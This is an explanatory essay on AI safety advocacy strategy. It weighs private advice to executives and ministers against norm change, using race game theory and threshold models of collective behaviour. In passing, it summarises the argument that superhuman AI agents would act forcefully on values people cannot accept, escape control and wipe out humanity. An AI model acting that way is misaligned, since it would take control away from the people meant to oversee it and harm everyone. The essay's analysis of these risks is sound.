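# Whom AI safety advocates should address: particular decision-makers or the wider culture

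## The question and the possible audiences

AI safety advocates are people and groups who try to get others to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. They disagree about whom to address. Some take specific requests to people who could carry them out, such as the head of an AI company, a minister or a legislator. Others try to change what AI researchers or the wider public regard as acceptable, and expect companies and governments to follow. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, estimates that roughly 500 people work in AI safety governance and that only about a fifth of them do advocacy rather than research. With so few advocates, spending time on one audience usually leaves less for the others.

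### What advocates fear and what they ask for

The fear starts from how companies build AI. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts a vast number of internal connections until the system performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Katja Grace points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the result is a mystery even to its makers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep making such systems more capable. Advocates worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. In the usual argument, which Grace summarises, superhuman AI agents would have values that people could not accept, would act forcefully on them, and would eventually wipe out humanity. Many advocates also expect AI systems to take over designing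 better AI systems, which might make progress too fast for anyone to check.

AI safety advocates also warn of dangers other than loss of control. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety advocacy* (2026), lists authoritarian rule through AI and a deadly engineered pandemic. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organises open letters on the subject, also names economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Plenty of informed people reject the argument about extinction, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many economists.

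Advocates' requests vary in ambition. Laws like California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act are at the modest end. They require frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents to the government. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, falls somewhere in the middle. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or even a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI goes much further in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which calls on governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit AI that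 can hack or automate AI research, and license advanced AI development.

Whom advocates should address depends partly on how much they are asking for. A company's leaders can decide to publish a safety protocol at any time, but no one person can order a worldwide ban.

The phrase "AI safety" also covers much work that has nothing to do with extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are matters of ordinary reliability. An advocate who appeals to "AI safety researchers" is therefore appealing to many people who have never worked on catastrophic risk and may not believe in it.

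### Two courses and two scales

Addressing decision-makers means giving a specific request or piece of advice to people who can carry it out. Cultural change is a shift, which no single person decides, in what many people in a profession or society believe, expect and condemn. Much of that shift concerns norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another, not only by law. One of Grace's examples is Victorian clothing, which many people think handsome but almost nobody wears in the street, even though nobody ever signed an agreement about it. If people came to condemn AI progress as broadly as they avoid wearing Victorian clothing, she suggests, that would influence job choices, company policies and national laws.

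Choosing between leaders and the public involves two separate questions, which people often treat as one. The first is whom the advocate addresses, on a scale from a single named decision-maker to a large population. Grace, who objects to unexamined talk of what "we" should do, lists scientists, funders, legislators, AI companies and public observers as people whose choices could slow AI. The second question is how the advocate expects change to happen. At one end of this scale, someone makes a decision: a minister signs, a parliament votes, or a chief executive cancels a project. At the other end, a norm shifts and thousands of people behave differently without being told to.

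Five examples fall at different points on the two scales.

| Example | Audience | Expected route to change |
|---|---|---|
| A private memo to a minister | One named person | A decision |
| A briefing for every member of a parliament | Several hundred named people | Mainly a decision, by vote |
| An appeal to AI researchers as a profession | A large but bounded group | Mainly a norm about acceptable work |
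| A protest outside a company | The company's leaders, and everyone who notices | A decision under pressure, or a norm |
| A film for the general public | A large population | Mainly a norm |

The memo is the clearest example of addressing a particular decision-maker. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), the CeSIA co-founder estimates that 70% of the organisation's work consists of private memos and letters, each written to a single policymaker. The writer of such a memo need not argue about extinction, and may simply tell an adviser that the minister can back a measure without political risk because another official document already uses the same framing.

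Parliamentary briefings reach a larger audience, but still one made up of specific people. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes how ControlAI's staff brief UK parliamentarians one at a time about extinction risk, then ask each to support binding regulation in public. No single member can pass a law, so many of them have to act together. Unlike a private memo, a public statement may make it easier for colleagues to speak up too, so asking for one is closer to changing a norm among politicians.

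An appeal to researchers can aim to change their culture or to bring about a particular decision. Grace suggests helping researchers who think their work might kill everyone to coordinate on not doing it, which depends much on what colleagues come to think of one another. Grace also suggests writing specific precautions for AI companies to take in well-defined future situations. The model is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers in recombinant DNA agreed on safety guidelines to replace an earlier moratorium on some of their experiments. The audience for this second effort is much the same, but the result would be a decision, in the form of written rules for companies to adopt.

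The protest's audience is harder to identify. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded, among other things, that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does too. That demand is addressed to a handful of people, but a protest puts pressure on them only if others notice it, such as employees, reporters and passers-by. Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that the way to pressure a company is to get immediate attention and come back every day. Published writing can have the same double audience. In *An easy coordination problem?*, a post on a public blog, Grace (2026) asks Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all lead AI companies, what really stops them from arranging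 a mutual pause.

The film's maker cannot know who will watch it or what viewers will be in a position to do. The maker hopes that viewers will talk, change their minds about what is tolerable, and eventually vote or choose jobs accordingly. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that trains people to make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, works on a similar basis. A film that ends by asking viewers to phone their representative about a particular bill is somewhat closer to the other end of the second scale.

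That last variation is a small instance of a common mixed case, the public campaign for a law, which addresses a large population but seeks a decision by a legislature. In the UK, for example, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. A supporter might therefore reasonably value the bill as much for the argument it starts as for its chances of passing.

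The two routes are even harder to separate in the Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Governments would impose the prohibition, but lifting it would depend partly on public opinion. The organisers also say they want to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Each signature is therefore both a demand on governments and a signal to other people about what respectable opinion now is.

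An advocate can also try to influence the wider culture through one person, for example by persuading an admired scientist to speak out in the hope of shifting a norm.

### Inside and outside game, salience and the Overton window

Campaigners in many fields distinguish between an inside game, working for change within institutions through access and expertise, and an outside game, working for it through public pressure. An official at a government AI institute is playing the inside game, while a hunger striker on the pavement is playing the outside game.

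*The invisible side of AI governance* describes how advocates from the outside game and experienced insiders approach officials differently. The outside-game advocate tends to use what the CeSIA co-founder calls the bazooka, which means arriving with prepared talking points, saying the urgent thing, and treating the meeting as the only chance. The insider starts as a useful assistant, finds out what the official is working on that month, helps with it, and perhaps months later becomes an adviser trusted enough to raise the real concern. The bazooka may do little harm in a parliament with hundreds of members, but in an executive where three or four connected people matter, one bad meeting can end an advocate's access.

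The distinction between the inside game and the outside game only partly matches the distinction between addressing decision-makers and addressing the wider culture. The CeSIA co-founder warns that inside versus outside, invisible versus visible, and executive versus legislative tend to go together but do not always. ControlAI's briefing of an MP, for instance, depends on access, but it takes place in a legislature and is fairly public. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are about as far inside the AI industry as anyone can be, yet they used a petition, a tool typical of outsiders, to reach a government.

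Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, regardless of which side they take. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is frightening but vote based on the cost of rent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that concern about AI is rising when pollsters ask about it, but that few people name AI unprompted as a top issue, though that number is climbing fast. Salience varies among specialists too. A keyword search for the essay, covering 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, found "cyber" in 518 and "superintelligence" in 15. These counts show which subjects organisations chose to raise, but not what they believe.

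The Overton window is the range of positions that a politician can voice without looking extreme. A requirement to report serious AI incidents probably falls inside it in most democracies, while a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI mostly does not. Inside players generally make requests that already fit the window, whereas outside players often try to move it so that a larger request will fit later. Even a measure that politicians could safely support can stall if its salience is low, because no voter is asking for it.

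### From private persuasion towards public work

For years most advocates deliberately avoided the public. They wanted to stop companies from building a deadly machine without drawing attention that might start a race to build one, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). The worry had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. One exception was the Existential Risk Observatory, whose founder writes in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* that it has been informing the public since 2021. But when Grace published her essay in December 2022, she was still complaining that people worried about extinction dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. In March 2023, hundreds of AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists signed an open letter asking for a pause on systems more powerful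 than OpenAI's GPT-4, as WIRED reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The Center for AI Safety followed that year with a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction, and in September protesters gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco, an event mentioned in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*.

Public work grew from there. In 2025 activists in the Bay Area, the UK and India went on hunger strike, and the October letter calling for a prohibition passed 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. By July 2026 it had 71,390. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which for decades had treated mass persuasion as a distraction, turned to public outreach, and its president, Nate Soares, toured with a book and spoke at the March 2026 protest. By summer 2026 more than 125 UK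 lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described talk of a slowdown inside the AI companies, including Altman's statement that he had discussed the need for one. Private work continued throughout, in meetings and memos that outsiders seldom hear about.

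## Arguments for advising particular decision-makers

Very few people can order a company to train a more powerful AI model, or to stop training one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of rivalry over superintelligence, models only two states because the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated in so few places. Within a company, the decision rests with a chief executive, a board and some senior researchers. An advocate can hope to speak to a good share of these people, but not of a national population.

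Advice is also useful only to people who can carry it out. Grace's suggestions for slowing AI include having a journal verify a new result and announce that it exists without publishing the details. Hardly anyone except journal editors could do that. The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* sorts whole strategies by who would carry them out. In its Plan B, the US government is willing to act but has no strong international agreement, so it builds a lead of a year or more and uses that lead for research into keeping AI under control. In Plan C, the government does little, and companies that are somewhat concerned have to manage without much government help. Plan B also involves sabotaging uncooperative projects abroad, which would not be useful advice for a chief executive.

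A request to particular decision-makers is also easier to revise than a public appeal. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview, list what their guest wants from each audience. Hardware engineers should build devices for verifying what other people's chips are doing. People working on policy should seek limits on how companies use their computing power, for instance 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. If 20% turns out to be too much, an adviser can go back to the same officials with a lower figure. By contrast, the March 2023 letter, which over 30,000 people signed, set its threshold at GPT-4. Companies have since released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can change the threshold on the signatories' behalf.

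The value of that flexibility depends on the advocate's aim. Grace points out that slowing a broad field takes little understanding, and that ignorant regulators do it every day, usually unintentionally. A blunt request is enough for an advocate who would welcome almost any delay, but not for one who wants companies to run a particular test before a particular kind of training run.

### Who "we" are

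People who discuss slowing AI often say that if "we" slow down, the other side might win, or that if "we" ask for regulation, it will damage "our" relationships with AI companies. Grace objects that they usually haven't noticed whom they are planning for. They tend to mean the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. These groups are small, and not obviously the ones the speaker can most influence. Even if none of them has a good option, someone else might.

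Grace's best example concerns China. Suppose that the United States would gladly pass laws against dangerous AI, but holds back because China would press ahead. Grace concludes that China is in an excellent position, since it could propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would accept, whereas most Americans who describe this situation conclude that nothing can be done. On this view, advocates should get that message to people in China. The same reasoning applies to the fear of betraying friends at AI companies. Even if it would be a betrayal for the AI safety community to call for regulation, plenty of people outside that community also have a stake and could call for it themselves.

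So a strategy open to anyone in the world has some value to anyone who can talk to the people who might carry it out. Grace has modest evidence that such conversations are possible. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred wrote back, much as Americans would have. Their replies show that some researchers answer email from strangers, but they are little evidence of whether a ministry in Beijing would take advice from abroad. Grace admits that being in the United States probably helps in getting the United States to listen.

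This argument supports only naming an audience, which could be as large as every voter in Ohio. It favours advising decision-makers only where one person or office could carry out the strategy.

Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs that the danger is "a massive deal, worth prioritizing" would bring a decent slowdown, though she says she doesn't have much evidence for this.

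A more recent blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), collects statements about AI risk from the heads of Western frontier developers. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis thinks it is probably non-negligible. All of them except Musk and Mark Zuckerberg signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. The leaders' companies still kept building AI. Perhaps these leaders are not convinced in Grace's sense, which included making the problem a priority. Or a leader may be quite convinced and still see no reason to stop, and a simple game shows how that could happen.

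### A race between two builders

In Grace's game, two players each choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 units and neither wins anything. Grace sets *p* at 0.5 and gets the following expected payoffs, with Player 1's first in each cell.

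| | Player 2 builds | Player 2 does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Player 1 does not build | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who builds alone has an expected payoff of −1, because building subtracts 1 and the player is then equally likely to gain or lose 10. When both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each loses 1 by building and has an even chance of losing another 10. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the catastrophe or to the rival.

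At these odds, each player does best by copying the other. If the other player builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10, whereas if the other abstains, building yields −1 and abstaining yields 0. It is therefore stable for both to build or for neither to build, and both players prefer the latter.

Grace describes what happens when the risk, *p*, is very low or very high, but she does not calculate where the outcome changes. The thresholds here are calculated from her rules. Against a player who abstains, building has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*, and abstaining is worth 0, so building is better when *p* is below 0.45. Against a player who builds, building has an expected value of −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so building is better when *p* is below 0.9.

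Building is therefore the better choice below 0.45, whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leads both to a result that neither wants. At *p* = 0.2, two builders get −3 each, when both could have had 0 by holding back. They need enforcement rather than an explanation of this, because each would still gain 5 by building while the other held back. A penalty above 5 would make mutual restraint stable, and one above 7 would make restraint the best choice even against a builder. Company leaders can't easily impose such penalties on one another, so the decision-maker to advise in this range is one who can, usually a government.

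When *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best to match the other, so they need mutual assurance. The confidence required falls as *p* rises. At *p* = 0.5, a player should abstain only if at least 80% confident that the rival will abstain too. The threshold is 50% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.75. In this range, a private talk with one leader may achieve nothing. A leader whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 will still build if the rival seems likely to. The adviser has to persuade both leaders, let each know that the other is persuaded, and preferably give them some way to check.

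When the probability of doom is above 0.9, neither player wants to build, even if the other does, so it is enough to inform each of them separately, with no treaty or trust. But this range exists only because building takes 1 unit from a player's payoff. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 anyway and saves only that 1 unit. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where building has no such penalty, abstaining regardless of the rival makes sense only if doom is certain. Its author notes, in reply to a reader, that the range would grow if the losing side's AI could also cause a catastrophe, since a second builder would then add to the danger.

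All these thresholds apply to the leaders' estimates of the risk. If the true risk is 0.95 and both leaders think it is 0.1, both will build. If one leader thinks it is 0.6 and the other thinks it is 0.2, both will probably build, because the second will build regardless and the first will follow.

Grace says she made up her parameters, and that human extinction is not really worth ten times the cost of the research. If each player loses 90 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 0.45 to 0.09 while the upper one stays at 0.9, so nearly all plausible beliefs lie in the range where assurance is what matters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the same pattern. The dilemma ends at a 10% chance of doom if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

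Amodei's and Musk's 10% would therefore favor racing on Grace's original numbers, and would be roughly the point where racing stops being the automatic choice on the more severe ones. An adviser can't learn much from a leader's stated probability without also knowing how that leader weighs extinction against victory. One reader of the blog post suggested that getting superintelligence soon might let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, so a chief executive might value winning far more than a citizen would.

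Real leaders also have more choices than to build or abstain. Grace tried a fuller model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half the benefit of one side's safety work spills over to the other. She gave uncontrolled AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even against a rival who put everything into racing, the best course in her model was to put everything into safety. This cut the chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but it brought the rival halfway to full safety. Grace thinks the model probably isn't very good, but it does suggest that an adviser could ask a single company to do safety research and give it away without waiting for its competitors.

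### A moratorium in a state's own interest

Most of the formal work on such races concerns states, not companies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating, with less attention to risk. *A* is the payoff for arriving first, *B* is the payoff for arriving second, and *c* is the loss that both suffer if either accelerates. *x* is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still arrives first against one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. For example, if accelerating would raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 10 more than second, then the expected gain from accelerating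 is 2, before subtracting the shared loss. Once both countries think that this loss exceeds 2, a mutual slowdown becomes stable.

In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. The researchers conclude that the two governments need common knowledge of the risks and ways to verify each other's conduct.

Roussel and colleagues study when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They fix the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the winner has raced and at zero if the winner has paused. They vary the harm a catastrophe would do, *C*, which they measure relative to the value of winning safely, set at 1. The result also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much of the prize goes to the winner, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

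If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty, the formulas in their appendix give two thresholds (the arithmetic is not theirs). When *C* is above about 1.6, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9 it prefers to pause even if its rival races. A government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as victory is good would therefore join a moratorium but not start one alone, while one that thinks it ten times as bad would pause whatever its rival did.

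If the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds also fall, to about 0.8 and 5.9. An adviser who can't change a minister's mind about the danger might therefore still make progress by proposing an agreement to share the benefits of AI, which would make coming second less frightening. More uncertainty about what superintelligence requires also lowers both thresholds, because sprinting is then a less certain way to win.

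In Roussel and colleagues' model, when one state is well ahead, the leader pauses while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. They call this situation Subversion. If the lead is 0.2 on the model's scale and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, pausing against a racing rival lowers the leader's chance of finishing first from 88% to about 62%. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%.

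One player's restraint protects nobody in Grace's game, because a single builder brings the whole risk, but it protects everyone considerably in the model of Roussel and colleagues. The results differ because "pausing" means different things in the two models. A state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model takes every precaution and may still reach superintelligence first, and safely, while a player who abstains in Grace's game does not build at all. Someone advising a leading company would want to know which of these the company would be doing.

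The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its mathematics establishes that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, which critics often deny. The claim that states are moving towards that point is weaker. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government AI safety institutes that followed, but founding an institute requires little of a state, and a government might do it while believing that *C* is far below 1.6. They also expect that with more than two players, a moratorium would be in the players' interest under fewer conditions. This is a problem for applying the model to AI companies, since there are more than two of them.

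### Leaders who lose their jobs or their lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, doubts that persuading a few companies would save the world. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both understood the danger and backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also expected five more groups to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. On this view, advocates who persuaded the ten current leaders would soon have others to persuade.

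Grace replies that a year's delay is worth having, because safety researchers would get another year of work done, relations between hostile governments might improve, and the public might change its mind quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. She also suspects that regulation and general distaste often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. The guest whom Rodriguez and Cox summarise thinks that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. He wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, the company or country in front has more influence than Yudkowsky allows. His argument is weaker when a close rival does its own research.

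A persuaded leader can also lose the job. Boards dismiss chief executives and voters dismiss governments, and Roussel and colleagues cite the four-year US presidential cycle as one reason a state may not behave like the single rational player in their model. Even the prospect of turnover can do damage. In Grace's game at *p* = 0.5, a player needs to be 80% confident that the other will hold back. If the rival's cautious leader has a 25% chance of being replaced by a reckless one, the player can't be that confident, and both sides build even though neither current leader wants to.

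An adviser can partly deal with this by asking for measures that outlast the person. A company can write a precaution into its published rules, and a legislature can put it into law. The next leader may repeal it, but has to do so openly and against some resistance. An adviser can also speak to the board, the deputy and the opposition party, although that means advising more than ten people.

### Access and silence

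An advocate who depends on a leader's goodwill has a reason not to annoy that leader. The patient insider the CeSIA co-founder describes may never find the right month to raise the real concern. Meanwhile, the leader can point to friendly relations with safety advocates as a sign of responsibility. Grace encountered a similar reluctance in the belief that pushing for slower progress would be "defecting" against AI researchers who were friends of the safety community and whose friendship was strategically valuable.

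She thinks the word gets the morality backwards. Most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them agree that the risk is serious, so asking them to be cautious is a way of cooperating with them. If advocates fear that companies will retaliate, she says, they should call it a fear of punishment. That clears up the ethics, but an adviser who speaks plainly may still lose access.

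Some people go further and take jobs at AI companies, expecting that being in the room will give them good options. Grace is sceptical because, if the usual argument about superhuman AI is right, the feelings of the people who switch it on matter very little once they do so. Even so, she would "pay a lot to be in the room to try". The objection seems to mean that access is worth having only as long as the adviser is prepared to use it up.

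Advocates can divide the work, as Grace's point about "we" suggests. Those with no contacts at a company can criticise it in public without harming those who have contacts there. This works best when the advocates with contacts don't ask the critics to be quiet, though the company may well ask them to do so.

### Governments that see the power before the danger

If a government learns that advanced AI would bring enormous power but does not come to believe that AI might escape control, it has every reason to build faster. Some advocates describe this as a valley, where an adviser who gives a minister only a partial understanding of AI makes matters worse. A government that has barely noticed advanced AI may still slow it down by accident, through rules about jobs or child safety. A government that fully understands it may see the AI itself as the threat and take drastic measures. In between,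 officials see a decisive military advantage, regard the rival country as the threat, and believe that caution means losing.

Grace's game can show the effect, again with made-up numbers. Suppose an official puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, counts it as a loss of 90, and thinks a lone builder would win 10. The lower threshold is 9%, so the official would hold back if the rival did. Now an adviser explains how powerful superintelligence would be, and the official raises the prize to 30. The threshold rises to about 24%, and the official, whose estimate of the risk hasn't changed, now wants to build regardless of what the rival does. To reverse this, the adviser would have to raise the official's estimate of the risk from 15% to above 24%.

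Several critics think that something like this has already happened. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who fear AI have so far only sped up its development and are on track to do so again. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is not surprised that the government came to believe the many warnings that human-level AI was close and tried to seize the technology. Bostrom's book did influence the entrepreneurs who founded OpenAI, but it is much harder to establish that warnings made governments interested in AI. Officials can also read company revenues and use the products, and might have become just as interested if no one had mentioned extinction.

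Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that greater concern about safety would lead to a stable agreement between Washington and Beijing. In a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, he argues that if both governments took the safety risk seriously, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. Any arms control agreement would then be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and tempting. In the models, neither government gains by breaking out if both think that losing control would be bad enough. If they think it only moderately bad, Aschenbrenner is right unless somebody can expose or penalize cheating.

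The effect of advising decision-makers depends heavily on what the adviser says. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk about the US defence department, warns that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control, then calls for complete national mobilisation to "protect, promote, and prepare". A defence official could easily remember the mobilisation and forget the warning. *Please Don’t Win the AI Race*, an essay aimed at Washington, sets loss of control aside as too unintuitive for a non-technical audience. It argues instead that pushing to win would be a major blunder even if American superintelligence stayed docile and in the right hands. An official who accepted this would want the prize less, and desire for the prize is what causes the trouble in the valley. But the official would have learned nothing about the danger of losing control, and might change course again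 after hearing from a more optimistic strategist.

Advisers can avoid much of the problem by making a narrower request. An official can require companies to report serious incidents without hearing that AI could give a country a decisive advantage. Some governments are also racing already. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stressed national leadership in the technology. An adviser in Washington therefore risks less by revealing that AI is powerful than an adviser to a government that has not yet considered racing.

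## Arguments for changing norms across a profession or society

A norm can outlast the decision-makers whom advocates persuade, since a chief executive can resign and a minister can lose an election. If most engineers, investors and voters condemned building dangerous AI, whoever replaced the executive or minister would face the same disapproval. However, nobody can order such a change, and the people who start one have little control over what the public ends up condemning.

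### Restraint without an agreement

Much coordinated behaviour needs no enforcement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because nearly everybody knows it is bad to eat. Grace complains that when people talk about coordination on AI, they usually picture a treaty that every party would like to break. If advanced AI is bad for every individual who might build it, she argues, restraint could come simply from spreading good information. This corresponds to the highest estimates of doom in her two-player game, where a builder who thinks doom is nearly certain stops without waiting for the rival.

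She admits that someone would still have to deal with people who are irrational or have unusual values. The harm from AI may also take longer to appear. A person who eats sand regrets it the same day, but a company may earn money from risky AI for years before anything terrible happens, if it ever does. Informed people still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

Other kinds of restraint don't require everyone to agree on the facts. Seeming weird is enough to stop people wearing Victorian dress in the street. A young researcher might avoid a certain kind of project for much the same reason, without having thought hard about the danger. Stigma adds moral blame. Grace's example is bestiality, which some people probably consider acceptable but very few would risk the disgrace of practising.

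Grace's last example is political correctness, where people punish those who break the norm and also fear being punished if they don't join in. She points out that such a norm could persist even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it. The appeal for an advocate is that people might shun an AI company without having any view on extinction, but the danger is that they would then have no particular reason to stop if the company became safer.

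Grace expects broad condemnation to affect job choices, company policies and laws, and it plausibly could. A graduate with several offers might turn down the one that would embarrass her socially. The company, finding it harder to hire, might adopt a precaution to reassure recruits. A legislator who notices that even engineers disapprove might decide that a restrictive law is safe to support. Other countries might pass similar laws without a treaty, because their governments also don't want to lose power to machines, or because they copy one another. To get this started, Grace suggests convincing demonstrations of risk, science fiction, television appearances, and help for people who are already worried.

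In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller expects public anger at AI to start with ordinary harms such as lost jobs, deepfake pornography, or terrorists hacking self-driving cars. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Lawyers and accountants who lose their work to AI would have the education, the free time and perhaps the savings to organise. Miller guesses that unemployment will provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years.

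Miller argues that public anger at AI developers would deprive them of staff, investment and services. Talented researchers would leave for computer games or cybersecurity, which also pay well and don't carry the same stigma. Investors would leave too, and because people extend moral disgust to whatever is associated with its target, Google's shareholders might come to think DeepMind tainted the whole corporation. Google would then have to sell or close DeepMind, or accept a lower share price. Lawyers, banks and cloud providers would refuse to work with AI developers, and legislators would turn the public's condemnation into law. Miller thinks global regulation of AI is probably impossible without global stigma.

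Miller's forecast is rather extreme. He imagines a public that holds AI researchers in about the same regard as convicted sex offenders. One reader objected that sexual content had not led to bans on the internet or video games, and that AI is much more profitable than human cloning and harder to separate from the rest of the economy. Miller replied that stigma had crushed other promising fields, including behaviour genetics. But none of those fields had revenue close to that of today's AI companies, so they are weak evidence that stigma could stop an industry with that much money.

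The essay takes no position on whether a backlash would be good, but Miller told readers in a reply that he would probably end up arguing for one. In another reply, he hoped for just enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that anyone physically hurt researchers. It is hard to see how anyone could control public hatred that precisely.

### Who goes first

A norm can spread only if people are willing to act on it, and most people first check whether others are doing so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), presents a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where each additional rioter lowers everyone else's chance of arrest, but he also mentions strikes and leaving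 a boring lecture. An AI engineer deciding whether to refuse a project is in a similar position.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will start breaking windows once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

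If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

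In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), because everyone whose threshold the current crowd has met will have joined by the next round. The crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered crowd this happens at 1%, since only one person in 100 has a threshold of 1 or less.

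The model implies that whose mind an advocate changes matters a great deal. In the stalled crowd, an advocate could persuade each of the 97 most reluctant people to lower their threshold by one and still see only one person act. But if only the most reluctant person became willing to go first, there would be two rioters, enough to bring in both people with a threshold of 2, and then everyone else. (These two variations are not Granovetter's, but they follow from his rule.) In practice, an advocate has no list of people's thresholds. Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does, so a quiet profession may be full of people who would object if two colleagues did.

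Real people are also less exact than Granovetter's model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that people in the model know precisely when enough others have joined and would wait forever until then. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest failed. When people could occasionally act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%, practically everyone was taking part within 25 rounds, because people who joined early sometimes supplied the numbers others were waiting for.

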